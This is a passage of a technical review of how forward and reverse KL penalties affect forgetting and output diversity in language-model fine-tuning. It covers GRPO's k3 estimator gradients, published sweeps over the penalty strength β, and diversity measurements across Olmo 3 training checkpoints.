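| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

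Some of the loss may come from a change of format. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a conversation benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero, which suggests that the model had stopped writing conversational answers. After GRPO, the rate was 42.0%.

In SFT, the distribution that forward KL covers is the training data, so the results are consistent with the mathematics. A set of arithmetic solutions contains no safety prompts, so covering it does nothing to preserve good answers to them. The prediction wrongly assumes that the data represent everything the model had already learned.

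Chen and colleagues explain the results with a simulation. The target had an old peak for earlier knowledge and a new peak for the new task, and they trained until the policy's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the policy was a single Gaussian, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting. Overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reverse KL. When the policy had two components, one already near the old peak, reverse KL moved the other component to the new peak and left the old one largely intact. Forward KL shifted some probability away from the old peak, and overlap there fell by 0.12.

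The forward-KL runs drew their data only from the new peak, as SFT does, and that alone favors forgetting the old one. The advantage of reverse KL also depended on distance, since the reverse-KL runs began to forget the old peak too when the new one was far from where the second component started.

The reverse-KL penalty also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets so little. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO without the penalty (β = 0) and saw performance gains and losses similar to those with it, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Without the penalty, training no longer minimises a reverse KL divergence from a target, so their simulation doesn't strictly describe those runs.

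In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Because learning rates and other settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with SFT, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old skills. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on earlier ones, while models trained with SFT lost old skills in reaching the same accuracy.

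They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting, using a network small enough to train many times. The network had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different policies were fully accurate. They fine-tuned the network on the digits and measured its accuracy on clothing. The forward KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL was nearly as good, at 0.93, so this result gives little reason to prefer a forward-KL penalty. In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

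The small network also let them separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. They computed the fully accurate labels closest to the original network's predictions, which preserve its relative probabilities among the correct digits. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This SFT still minimized forward KL, so the direction of the divergence doesn't itself cause the forgetting. Forgetting depends more on how far the data move the model from its starting point.

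One experiment compared four methods on science questions to find out why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on the policy's correct samples stayed close. Ordinary SFT and a method that contrasts correct and incorrect answers from outside sources moved further away. The important difference was therefore sampling from the policy, not learning from wrong answers.

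Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the fully accurate policy with the smallest D(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting model. That policy keeps the original ratio between correct answers. This seems to conflict with the proof in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that unpenalised training ends on a single answer. The results differ because the first theorem assumes that each round fits the policy almost perfectly to its own correct samples, while ordinary training takes a small gradient step each round, and those steps favour A.

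Distance from the starting model doesn't fully explain forgetting either. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, SFT on the larger model's responses moved it further than SFT on its own responses (48.4 against 39.3) but caused less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6).

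It is also surprising that the model forgot so much when trained on its own correct responses, because those responses come from almost the same distribution as the labels that worked best in the digit experiment. A likely reason is that five sampled responses per prompt represent a language model's distribution poorly, whereas the labels in the digit experiment cover only ten digits. When Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or exceeded its earlier accuracy with little or no forgetting.

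Both groups measured accuracy on other tasks, which is weak evidence about the variety of responses to a single prompt. A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems while its average accuracy stays stable. Li and colleagues found that models trained with reverse KL or no penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before.

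## How the penalty is computed in training, and which direction results

The targets derived so far assume that training follows the gradient of the penalty as written. But training software estimates the divergence from sampled tokens, and how it uses the estimate can change the direction of the penalty. The usual form of GRPO estimates the reverse KL divergence but updates the policy along a forward-KL gradient.

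### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a language model. Scoring one response takes little computation, so the software samples a response from the policy, runs the reference model once over the same text, and subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each token from the policy's. The sum of these differences is an estimate of D(π‖π_ref). It is correct on average but noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can even be negative, although the true divergence can't be.

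Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas. With r now standing for the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −ln r,

k2 = (ln r)²/2,

k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

k1 is the plain log ratio. k2 is never negative, but its average is slightly off. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over samples from the policy, r averages Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so the extra term averages zero and k3 keeps the correct average. It is also never negative, because ln r never exceeds r − 1.

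Schulman tested k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions with variance 1. When the means were 0.1 apart, the true divergence was 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times that value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The average of k2 was off by 0.2%, but this error grew to 25% when the means were 1 apart and the true divergence was 0.5 nats. k3 looked strictly better than the others because it had no bias and the smallest standard deviation.

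Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, object that this fails when the two distributions differ a lot, because r can then be enormous. The partly trained policy from the earlier three-part split of the forward-KL penalty shows the problem on a small scale:

| Response | π_ref | π | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
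| B (correct) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C (wrong) | 0.68 | 0.09 | −2.02 | 2.04 | 4.53 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.17 |

The true divergence is 0.80 nats. Here k3 is noisier than k1 because the policy produces C far less often than the reference model does.

### In the reward or in the loss

The software can include the estimate in either the reward or the loss. In the first case, it subtracts β times the estimate from the reward and treats the result as a fixed number, which determines how strongly training reinforces the response. PPO in RLHF usually does this with k1, and so did the training that used an adaptive controller to adjust β. In the second case, the software adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates that term with respect to the model's parameters. GRPO does this with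 k3.

The two placements generally give different gradients. The divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. Writing ∇ for the gradient, and E for an average over the policy's samples,

∇D(π‖π_ref) = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln π]

for any estimate k with the correct average. Automatic differentiation of the loss computes only E[∇k], because it treats the sampled responses as given. Putting the estimate in the reward supplies only E[k ∇ln π].

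### What each estimate does when differentiated

The derivations need one identity. Probabilities always sum to one, so

E[∇ln π] = Σ π(y) × ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0.

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of k1 is just ∇ln π. Its average is zero, and k1 in the loss adds noise without any penalty. The entire gradient of the reverse KL divergence must then come from the other term:

∇D(π‖π_ref) = E[ln(π/π_ref) ∇ln π].

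This is what k1 in the reward supplies.

Differentiating k2 gives ln(π/π_ref) ∇ln π, which averages to the same expression. So using k2 in the loss gives the correct reverse-KL gradient on average, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

For k3, the gradient is (1 − r) ∇ln π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

E[∇k3] = −Σ π(y) × [π_ref(y)/π(y)] × ∇ln π(y) = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇ln π(y) = ∇D(π_ref‖π).

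Weighting by the ratio r turns an average over the policy's responses into an average over the reference model's, so a formula whose value estimates the reverse KL divergence has the gradient of the forward KL divergence.

The next table shows the average push on each response's score in the example. The model has one adjustable score per response, and the penalty coefficient is 1. A positive push makes the response more likely.

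| Implementation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | −0.269 | 0.015 | 0.254 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.600 | 0.010 | 0.590 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.331 | 0.005 | −0.336 |

Putting k3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. The estimate is largest for C, which the policy already produces too rarely, so subtracting the estimate from the reward makes C even rarer.

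### What this means for GRPO

Tang and Munos conclude that the usual implementation minimises "reverse-KL", while GX-Chen and colleagues, citing them, write that GRPO may have "incidentally estimated the forward KL". Both mean D(π_ref‖π), because Tang and Munos swap the two names. Strictly, GRPO estimates the reverse divergence, D(π‖π_ref), but the gradient of its estimate is that of the forward divergence.

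Tang and Munos call the effect incidental because it comes entirely from the term Schulman added to reduce noise. The estimate −ln r + λ(r − 1) has the correct average for every λ, but when it is used in the loss, its gradient is λ times the forward-KL gradient, so λ, which should affect only the noise, sets the strength of the penalty.

Liu and colleagues describe the same gradient as a first-order approximation to the reverse-KL gradient. The two descriptions are compatible. For a sampled response, k3 in the loss multiplies ∇ln π by 1 − r, while the reverse-KL gradient multiplies it by −ln r. If the policy has made a response 20% more likely, these factors are 0.17 and 0.18. If it has made the response a million times more likely, they are 1 and 13.8, so k3 does little to suppress a response that exploits the reward. If it has made the response a thousand times less likely, they are −999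 and −6.9.

That last case weakens the main practical argument for the forward direction, that it restores lost answers. When B's probability has fallen to 0.01%, the forward push on it is strong on average, but with k3 nearly all of that push comes from the one sample in 10,000 that is B, where r is 200. Most batches contain no such sample. If the forward-KL penalty were computed on the reference model's own responses, one sample in 50 would be B.

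GRPO also differs from the penalised objective in dividing rewards by their standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with pass/fail rewards, this makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √p for each prompt, where p is the policy's accuracy. The division multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)) but leaves the penalty's unchanged, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker as accuracy approaches 100%. In the example at β = 0.1, GRPO's scaling lowers the forward-KL target's share of wrong answers from 6.6% to about 0.5%.

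### Tokens and whole responses

The derivations above treat a response as a single choice, but most software applies the estimates token by token, which introduces another discrepancy. Suppose the policy chooses each of two openings as often as the reference model does, but the text that follows diverges from the reference by 5 nats after one opening and not at all after the other. A penalty on whole responses would make the divergent opening rarer, while a per-token loss would not change how often the policy chooses it. The per-token loss omits the effect of a token on what comes later.

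With k3, the gradient of the per-token loss is, on average, the gradient of the next-token forward KL divergence, D(π_ref‖π), over prefixes sampled from the policy. The forward KL divergence between whole responses would average over prefixes sampled from the reference model instead. Tang and Munos note that the gradient of GRPO's penalty is therefore not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The penalty can raise the probability of a next token that the policy underweights relative to the reference model, but it can't train the policy on prefixes that the policy no longer generates.

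Putting k1 in the reward and crediting each token with its own log ratio and all later ones fixes this, but it can conflict with GRPO's normalisation. If every response in a group is correct, the only differences in reward come from the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so even a tiny penalty has full strength. Yao and colleagues report that GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed for all three Qwen3 models they trained. Their method adds the log ratios after the normalisation. On AIME 2024, the 30-billion-parameter model reached a pass@16 of 63.9% with this method, compared with 51.3% with the penalty in the loss, but the 4-billion-parameter model did worse (41.1% compared with 46.5%).

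### Experiments with the four combinations

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a problem with 100 possible outputs. With k3 in the loss, the policy approached the forward-KL target and stayed away from the reverse-KL one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β = 0.001. The k3 loss and the correct reverse-KL gradient gave similar rewards at the same divergence, probably because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. The results differed clearly when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, because the two distributions started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL divergence, while the k3 loss made little progress.

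Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with fresh samples for each update and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Instead of GRPO, they used a method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the clash described above.

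| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, best accuracy of the four |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable, lower accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

k1 in the loss should have behaved like training without a penalty, and in the stable runs it did. Shah and colleagues suggest that its noise caused the instability in the others. Llama was more sensitive than Qwen, and its training was stable at only one of the four values of β. They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to bias and variance in general. The sign of the push in the example suggests a more specific cause, since this version can reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

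They compared the two stable versions on two mathematics tests and on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A further test on Qwen used the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for k3 as well as k1. With either estimate, this did better than using k3 in the loss alone, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions. This suggests that the gradient matters more than the choice of formula.

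The comparison doesn't show that reverse KL is better when each direction uses its best β. The same β doesn't necessarily penalize both versions equally, and lowering β improved accuracy for both, so k1 may have benefited from a weaker effective penalty. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, trained to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, did best with no penalty.

Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and the forward KL divergence from the reference model during the Qwen runs on MATH. Entropy was lower with k1 in the reward, and the forward divergence was lower with k3 in the loss. Both results fit the gradients derived above, and the entropy difference is in the direction the textbook account predicts. But higher entropy may only mean more wrong answers, as in the forward-KL target, and they did not count distinct correct solutions.

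### Slightly outdated samples

Training often makes several updates from one batch, or generates responses while updates are still running, so the samples come from an older policy, π_old. None of the averages above then holds exactly. k1 in the loss no longer averages to zero, because

E_old[∇ln π] = −∇D(π_old‖π),

where E_old averages over the older policy's samples. Minimising that loss pushes the policy away from its own recent version.

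The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by w = π(y)/π_old(y), and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the gradients for each direction. This weight is very noisy for long responses. If every token in a 300-token response has become 1% more likely, w is about 20. Software therefore usually weights each token separately, which is less noisy but inexact. PPO-style training multiplies the whole reward signal by these weights, so a penalty in the reward is weighted automatically. Liu and colleagues point out that implementations with the penalty in the loss usually omit the weights.

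Shah and colleagues tested much older samples by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the Countdown puzzles with β = 0.005, using samples generated 5, 10 or 20 steps earlier. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at a lag of 10 steps, and k1 in the reward again gave the better final model. So even a gradient in the unintended direction can stabilise training. Periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

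### Papers that report a reverse-KL penalty

A model reported as trained using GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty may have been trained with a forward-KL gradient. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained with k3 in the loss. If such a model becomes less diverse, that is not evidence against reverse KL, and an experiment that replaces this penalty with an explicit forward-KL penalty may be comparing two versions of forward KL. The logged divergence is still a valid estimate of reverse KL on fresh samples, because k3's value is correct on average.

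The direction of the penalty depends on the estimator's formula, whether the software differentiates that formula, and which policy generated the samples, so the estimator's name alone doesn't identify it. For example, the training library verl has an option, k3+, that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2, which makes it a true reverse-KL penalty for each token. ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, uses k2 in the loss directly. The direction matters most in long runs with a small β, where the policy moves far enough from the reference model for the gradients of the two directions to differ.

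## How much diversity is lost, and how much the penalty's strength controls

Fine-tuned models often lose more than half of their measured diversity. In the best-documented case, most of the loss came in training stages with no KL penalty. Experiments that vary the penalty's strength, β, have produced conflicting results on whether a stronger penalty prevents the loss.

### The gap between SFT and RLHF

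Kirk and colleagues made an early systematic comparison. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 117,000 posts with human summaries, and then by PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, at five sizes. These are the OPT scores at the smallest and largest sizes:

| Measure | 125M, SFT | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, SFT | 6.7B, RLHF |
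|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, same post (EAD) | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post (embedding distance) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Meaning, across posts (embedding distance) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

RLHF removed 87% of the embedding distance between a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of the same post, but summaries of different posts stayed as far apart as before. LLaMA's summaries of the same post also became much less varied, although a classifier that looks for contradictions between summaries found no meaningful difference.

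However, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models trained to follow instructions. They suspect that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, work badly on longer answers.

They also varied the penalty coefficient for LLaMA, using β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Summaries of the same post became less varied as β rose, and GPT-4 generally judged them worse. A stronger penalty should have had the opposite effect on variety, by keeping the policy nearer the SFT model.

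The target distribution implies the opposite, that a larger β should preserve more diversity. At β = 1, a one-point advantage in score should multiply a summary's probability relative to another's by only 2.7, which would leave much of the SFT model's variety in place. The policies trained with a large β therefore probably ended far from their targets. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation. Their error bars show the spread across posts, not across repeated training runs, and Ziegler and colleagues had found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences. Four settings on one task are weak evidence that a strong penalty reduces diversity, but they show that raising β is not a dependable way to restore it.

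### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint after every training stage, which let Karouzos and colleagues measure the loss of diversity at each stage. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They drew 16 responses to each prompt and removed any reasoning text before scoring the final answers.

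The 13 models are the pretrained base model and three lines of descendants:

- The Think line learned to reason step by step. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It started from the Think model as it stood after SFT, and went through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. It then had its own DPO and reinforcement learning stages.
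- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks.

The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
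| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines used the same reinforcement learning stage, a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues describe RL-Zero as having no penalty either, and SFT has no reference model. DPO is therefore the only stage in the table with a reverse-KL term in its derivation, and it accounts for 4 points of the diversity loss in one line and 23 in the other.

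Nearly all of the Think line's diversity loss came before any stage that involved a reference model. This is strong evidence against the KL penalty being the main cause of diversity collapse, at least for these models.

The 23 points in the Instruct line don't measure the effect of the penalty either, because DPO also trains on preferences, which favour some responses over others regardless of the regulariser, and no run varied β. Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's larger effect in the Instruct line to its starting point, since the Think model had little diversity left to lose. They also call DPO's objective mode seeking by construction. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same objective had very different effects in the two lines and raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

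Reinforcement learning then removed 37 points on GSM8K, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT and DPO. This stage used no KL penalty, so the loss is consistent with the theory of unpenalised training.

Karouzos and colleagues' data can't support their suggestion that removing KL penalties, as in RL-Zero, may be one of the changes needed to keep models from ending at such low diversity. The Think and Instruct lines also had no penalty during reinforcement learning, and they still ended with about a third of the base model's diversity. RL-Zero differs from them mainly in having skipped SFT and DPO.

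RL-Zero also changed much less in other ways, and a model that has hardly changed will keep most of its variety. Its six models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model picked RL-Zero's stories over the base model's about half the time.

### Why SFT removed so much

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's early loss of diversity to its data, which came from two related teachers that write in similar ways. A model that imitates them closely will inherit their narrow range. The Instruct line provides some support for this explanation, since its second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. Imitation can therefore restore lost diversity when the examples are broader.

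However, the data differed in more than breadth. The Instruct examples had no reasoning traces and included conversations and calls to software tools. No run changed only the number of teachers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more teachers from the effects of style, length or subject matter.

Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer immediately to test whether reasoning before answering causes the loss of diversity. Diversity barely changed on most tasks, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 28 points on algebra problems. They conclude that training had reduced diversity in the model itself, and that changing the response format can't restore it.

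Their summarisation scores fit that conclusion less well. On Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of summaries that a judge preferred to human-written ones fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries.

### Wrong answers and narrowing among correct ones

Some of the lost diversity was among incorrect responses. Karouzos and colleagues also computed diversity scores for correct responses alone on six tasks with checkable answers, which show how much of the loss remains without the mistakes. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and the last column divides the drop in diversity among correct responses by the drop among all responses.

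| Task | All responses: base → Instruct | Correct responses: base → Instruct | Drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
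| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the apparent collapse in diversity came from wrong programs disappearing. On the other five tasks, most of the drop remained when only correct answers were compared. The paper's summary gives 38% for MBPP, which is hard to reconcile with its scores, since they imply 62% for the Instruct model and about 65% for Think.

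The comparison is also imperfect because a problem counts toward a model's score only if that model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. The trained model's scores therefore include harder problems that the base model's exclude, and correct answers to harder problems may naturally be more or less varied than correct answers to easier ones.

One RL-Zero model shows why diversity among correct programs needs to be measured separately. After a longer run on programming problems, it solved about two thirds of HumanEval on the first attempt, compared with less than a fifth for the base model. Its overall embedding distance was 0.439, slightly higher than the base model's, but the distance among correct programs had fallen from 0.123 to 0.071. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty had made the correct solutions less varied, even though the overall distance showed no loss.

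A model can also be less varied overall and still offer a wider range of useful responses. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed counting the different responses that meet a quality standard. Its 108 programming tasks specify the input and leave the model to decide what to compute. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs were different if they returned different results.

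Suppose a base model writes 16 programs, and three are valid and do different things. It scores 3/16, or 0.19. If a tuned model also writes 16 programs, and 14 are valid but do only seven different things, it scores 7/16, or 0.44, although its valid programs are more alike.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Models trained by DPO or reinforcement learning wrote valid programs that were less varied than those from SFT or base models, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they produced more distinct ones in total. Preference-tuned models also scored higher in story writing when the diversity measure took quality into account. The result applies to users who draw several samples and discard the bad ones. Both this study and the one that found narrowing among correct answers in the Olmo models found that good responses became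 more alike, so their results are consistent.

### What the lost diversity bought

There is no fixed exchange rate between diversity and performance. The Instruct line's results on algebra problems show how much it can vary from one stage to the next:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Pass@16 | Distance, all responses | Distance, correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 76% | 0.146 | 0.119 |
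| After SFT | 56% | 83% | 0.132 | 0.110 |
| After DPO | 51% | 82% | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| After reinforcement learning | 71% | 81% | 0.057 | 0.057 |

SFT raised accuracy by 6 points and reduced embedding distance by a tenth. DPO then removed nearly half of the remaining distance and lowered accuracy by 5 points, though its preference data were not mainly about algebra and may have improved other qualities. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 20 points and reduced the distance by a further 0.014. Pass@16 stayed above the base model's throughout, so on this test the loss of diversity did not stop the model from finding correct answers within 16 attempts.

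In story writing, both the gain in judged quality and the loss of diversity were larger. A judge model preferred the final Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The effective number of different stories among 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

The loss of diversity also reduces what a user gains from sampling repeatedly. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, mostly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared two models that were both about 49% accurate on algebra. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics, but by only 7 for the Think model answering without reasoning, whose correct answers were half as varied.

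On HumanEval, Think was ahead of Instruct on the first attempt (88% against 81%) but slightly behind after 16 attempts (96% against 98%). A developer who plans to run tests and keep any program that passes could reasonably prefer Instruct.

### Limits of the Olmo evidence

The Olmo study covers one model family at one size. It has one training run per checkpoint, so it can't show how much of a 4- or 5-point change is chance. The Instruct line started from a Think checkpoint, so the lines are not independent. HumanEval, IFEval and the two sets of MATH problems overlap with the SFT or DPO data, although Karouzos and colleagues report similar patterns on tasks without that overlap.

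The low sampling temperature also affects the measured diversity. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from minor alternatives that training made less likely and low-temperature sampling then made too rare to appear in the samples.

Karouzos and colleagues checked the base model at its recommended temperature of 1 and found that the lower setting had reduced its embedding distance by 11% on average, which is small compared with a 62% loss. But they did not repeat the check for the trained models, where a low temperature could hide the most diversity.

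### Varying β when the best answers are known

The Olmo developers never varied a KL penalty, but a small planning experiment shows what its strength controls. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. They first trained it to imitate random valid paths, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for any other. They measured diversity as the number of different valid paths among 100 samples for the same start and destination.

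Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, then kept losing diversity until it produced only one path for each pair of points. Its accuracy on new pairs also began to fall.

Wang and colleagues prove that diversity tends to fall even when every answer is correct. Suppose n next steps are valid, the model never takes an invalid one, and each valid step k has a score s_k that a softmax converts to a probability. The divergence of the policy π from an even spread u over the valid steps is

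D(u‖π) = ln Σ e^(s_k) − (average of s_k) − ln n.

Every sampled path earns 1, so each update raises the score of the step the model took and lowers the scores of the others. The expected change in each score is zero, which leaves the middle term unchanged on average. But the first term is convex in the scores, so these random changes increase it on average. The policy therefore drifts away from an even spread by chance, even though all the paths earn the same reward.

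The result applies less directly to GRPO, which subtracts the average reward in each group. When every sampled answer is correct, this subtraction leaves no reward to reinforce, so the drift stops. The drift can continue on problems where the model still makes occasional mistakes.

With a KL penalty, the model kept many paths, but its training accuracy stopped short of 100%. A stronger penalty gave more diversity and lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues derive where training comes to rest. For any step that keeps some probability, that probability is proportional to

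π_base(k) × e^(p(k)/β),

where π_base(k) is the original model's probability of taking step k, and p(k) is the chance that the path turns out valid after it. This is the reverse-KL target applied to one step at a time.

The formula also shows when the penalty seriously lowers accuracy. At the last step of a path, where a choice is simply right or wrong, if the original model is right 80% of the time, the trained model is right 92% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.2. A moderate penalty should therefore lower accuracy only slightly, and most of the visible trade-off should come from strong penalties.

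Wang and colleagues use the same formula to explain why researchers disagree about the penalty. The penalty preserves useful alternatives when the original model gives valid steps reasonable probabilities, but if that model rarely takes a valid step, the penalty keeps that step rare.

The planning results conflict with the summarisation sweep by Kirk and colleagues, where a stronger penalty reduced diversity. Because the planning task has an exact reward and a tiny model, training can get much closer to its target, so the task is better evidence of what the penalty does in principle. The summarisation sweep is more informative about what can go wrong when PPO optimises a learned reward.

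### A weaker penalty and the loss of steerability

In a more recent sweep, reported in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured what they call steerability, a model's ability to answer from a point of view that its training did not favour. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models towards one side and then asked them to answer from the other.

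In both RLHF with Llama-3.1 and DPO with GPT-4.1 mini, models trained with a weaker KL penalty were less steerable after the same number of training steps. In the RLHF runs, the model chose among a few fixed answers, so the average reward and the KL divergence could be computed exactly, without sampling. A shortage of samples from the less favoured side therefore can't explain the loss of steerability in those runs.

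The sweep doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's strength from that of the amount of training. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further in the same number of steps, and Dierking and colleagues found that extra steps also reduced steerability. Their result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty acted much like stopping earlier. Separating the two effects would require comparing models with different values of β that had moved equally far towards the trained side.

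SFT caused the same loss with no KL penalty. Early in the first pass through the data, models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, and steerability fell with further training. By the end, Llama-3.1 could hardly be steered and had mostly stopped recognising which answer matched the requested view.

Dierking and colleagues restored that ability by briefly fine-tuning the Llama models to identify which answer expressed which view. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept the default answers they had learned. The two tasks were worded similarly, so some of the recovery may be simple transfer. Still, the quick recovery suggests that training had made the other view hard to reach but had not erased it.

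A model could give the same answer every time by default and still change it on request, so steerability differs from variety among responses to one prompt. The experiments also rewarded one side of every question, which ordinary post-training rarely does so consistently.

### Training after accuracy has stopped improving

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to how long training continues and on which problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem, then tested it on two harder sets, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

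| Average of the two tests | After epoch 5 | After epoch 20 |
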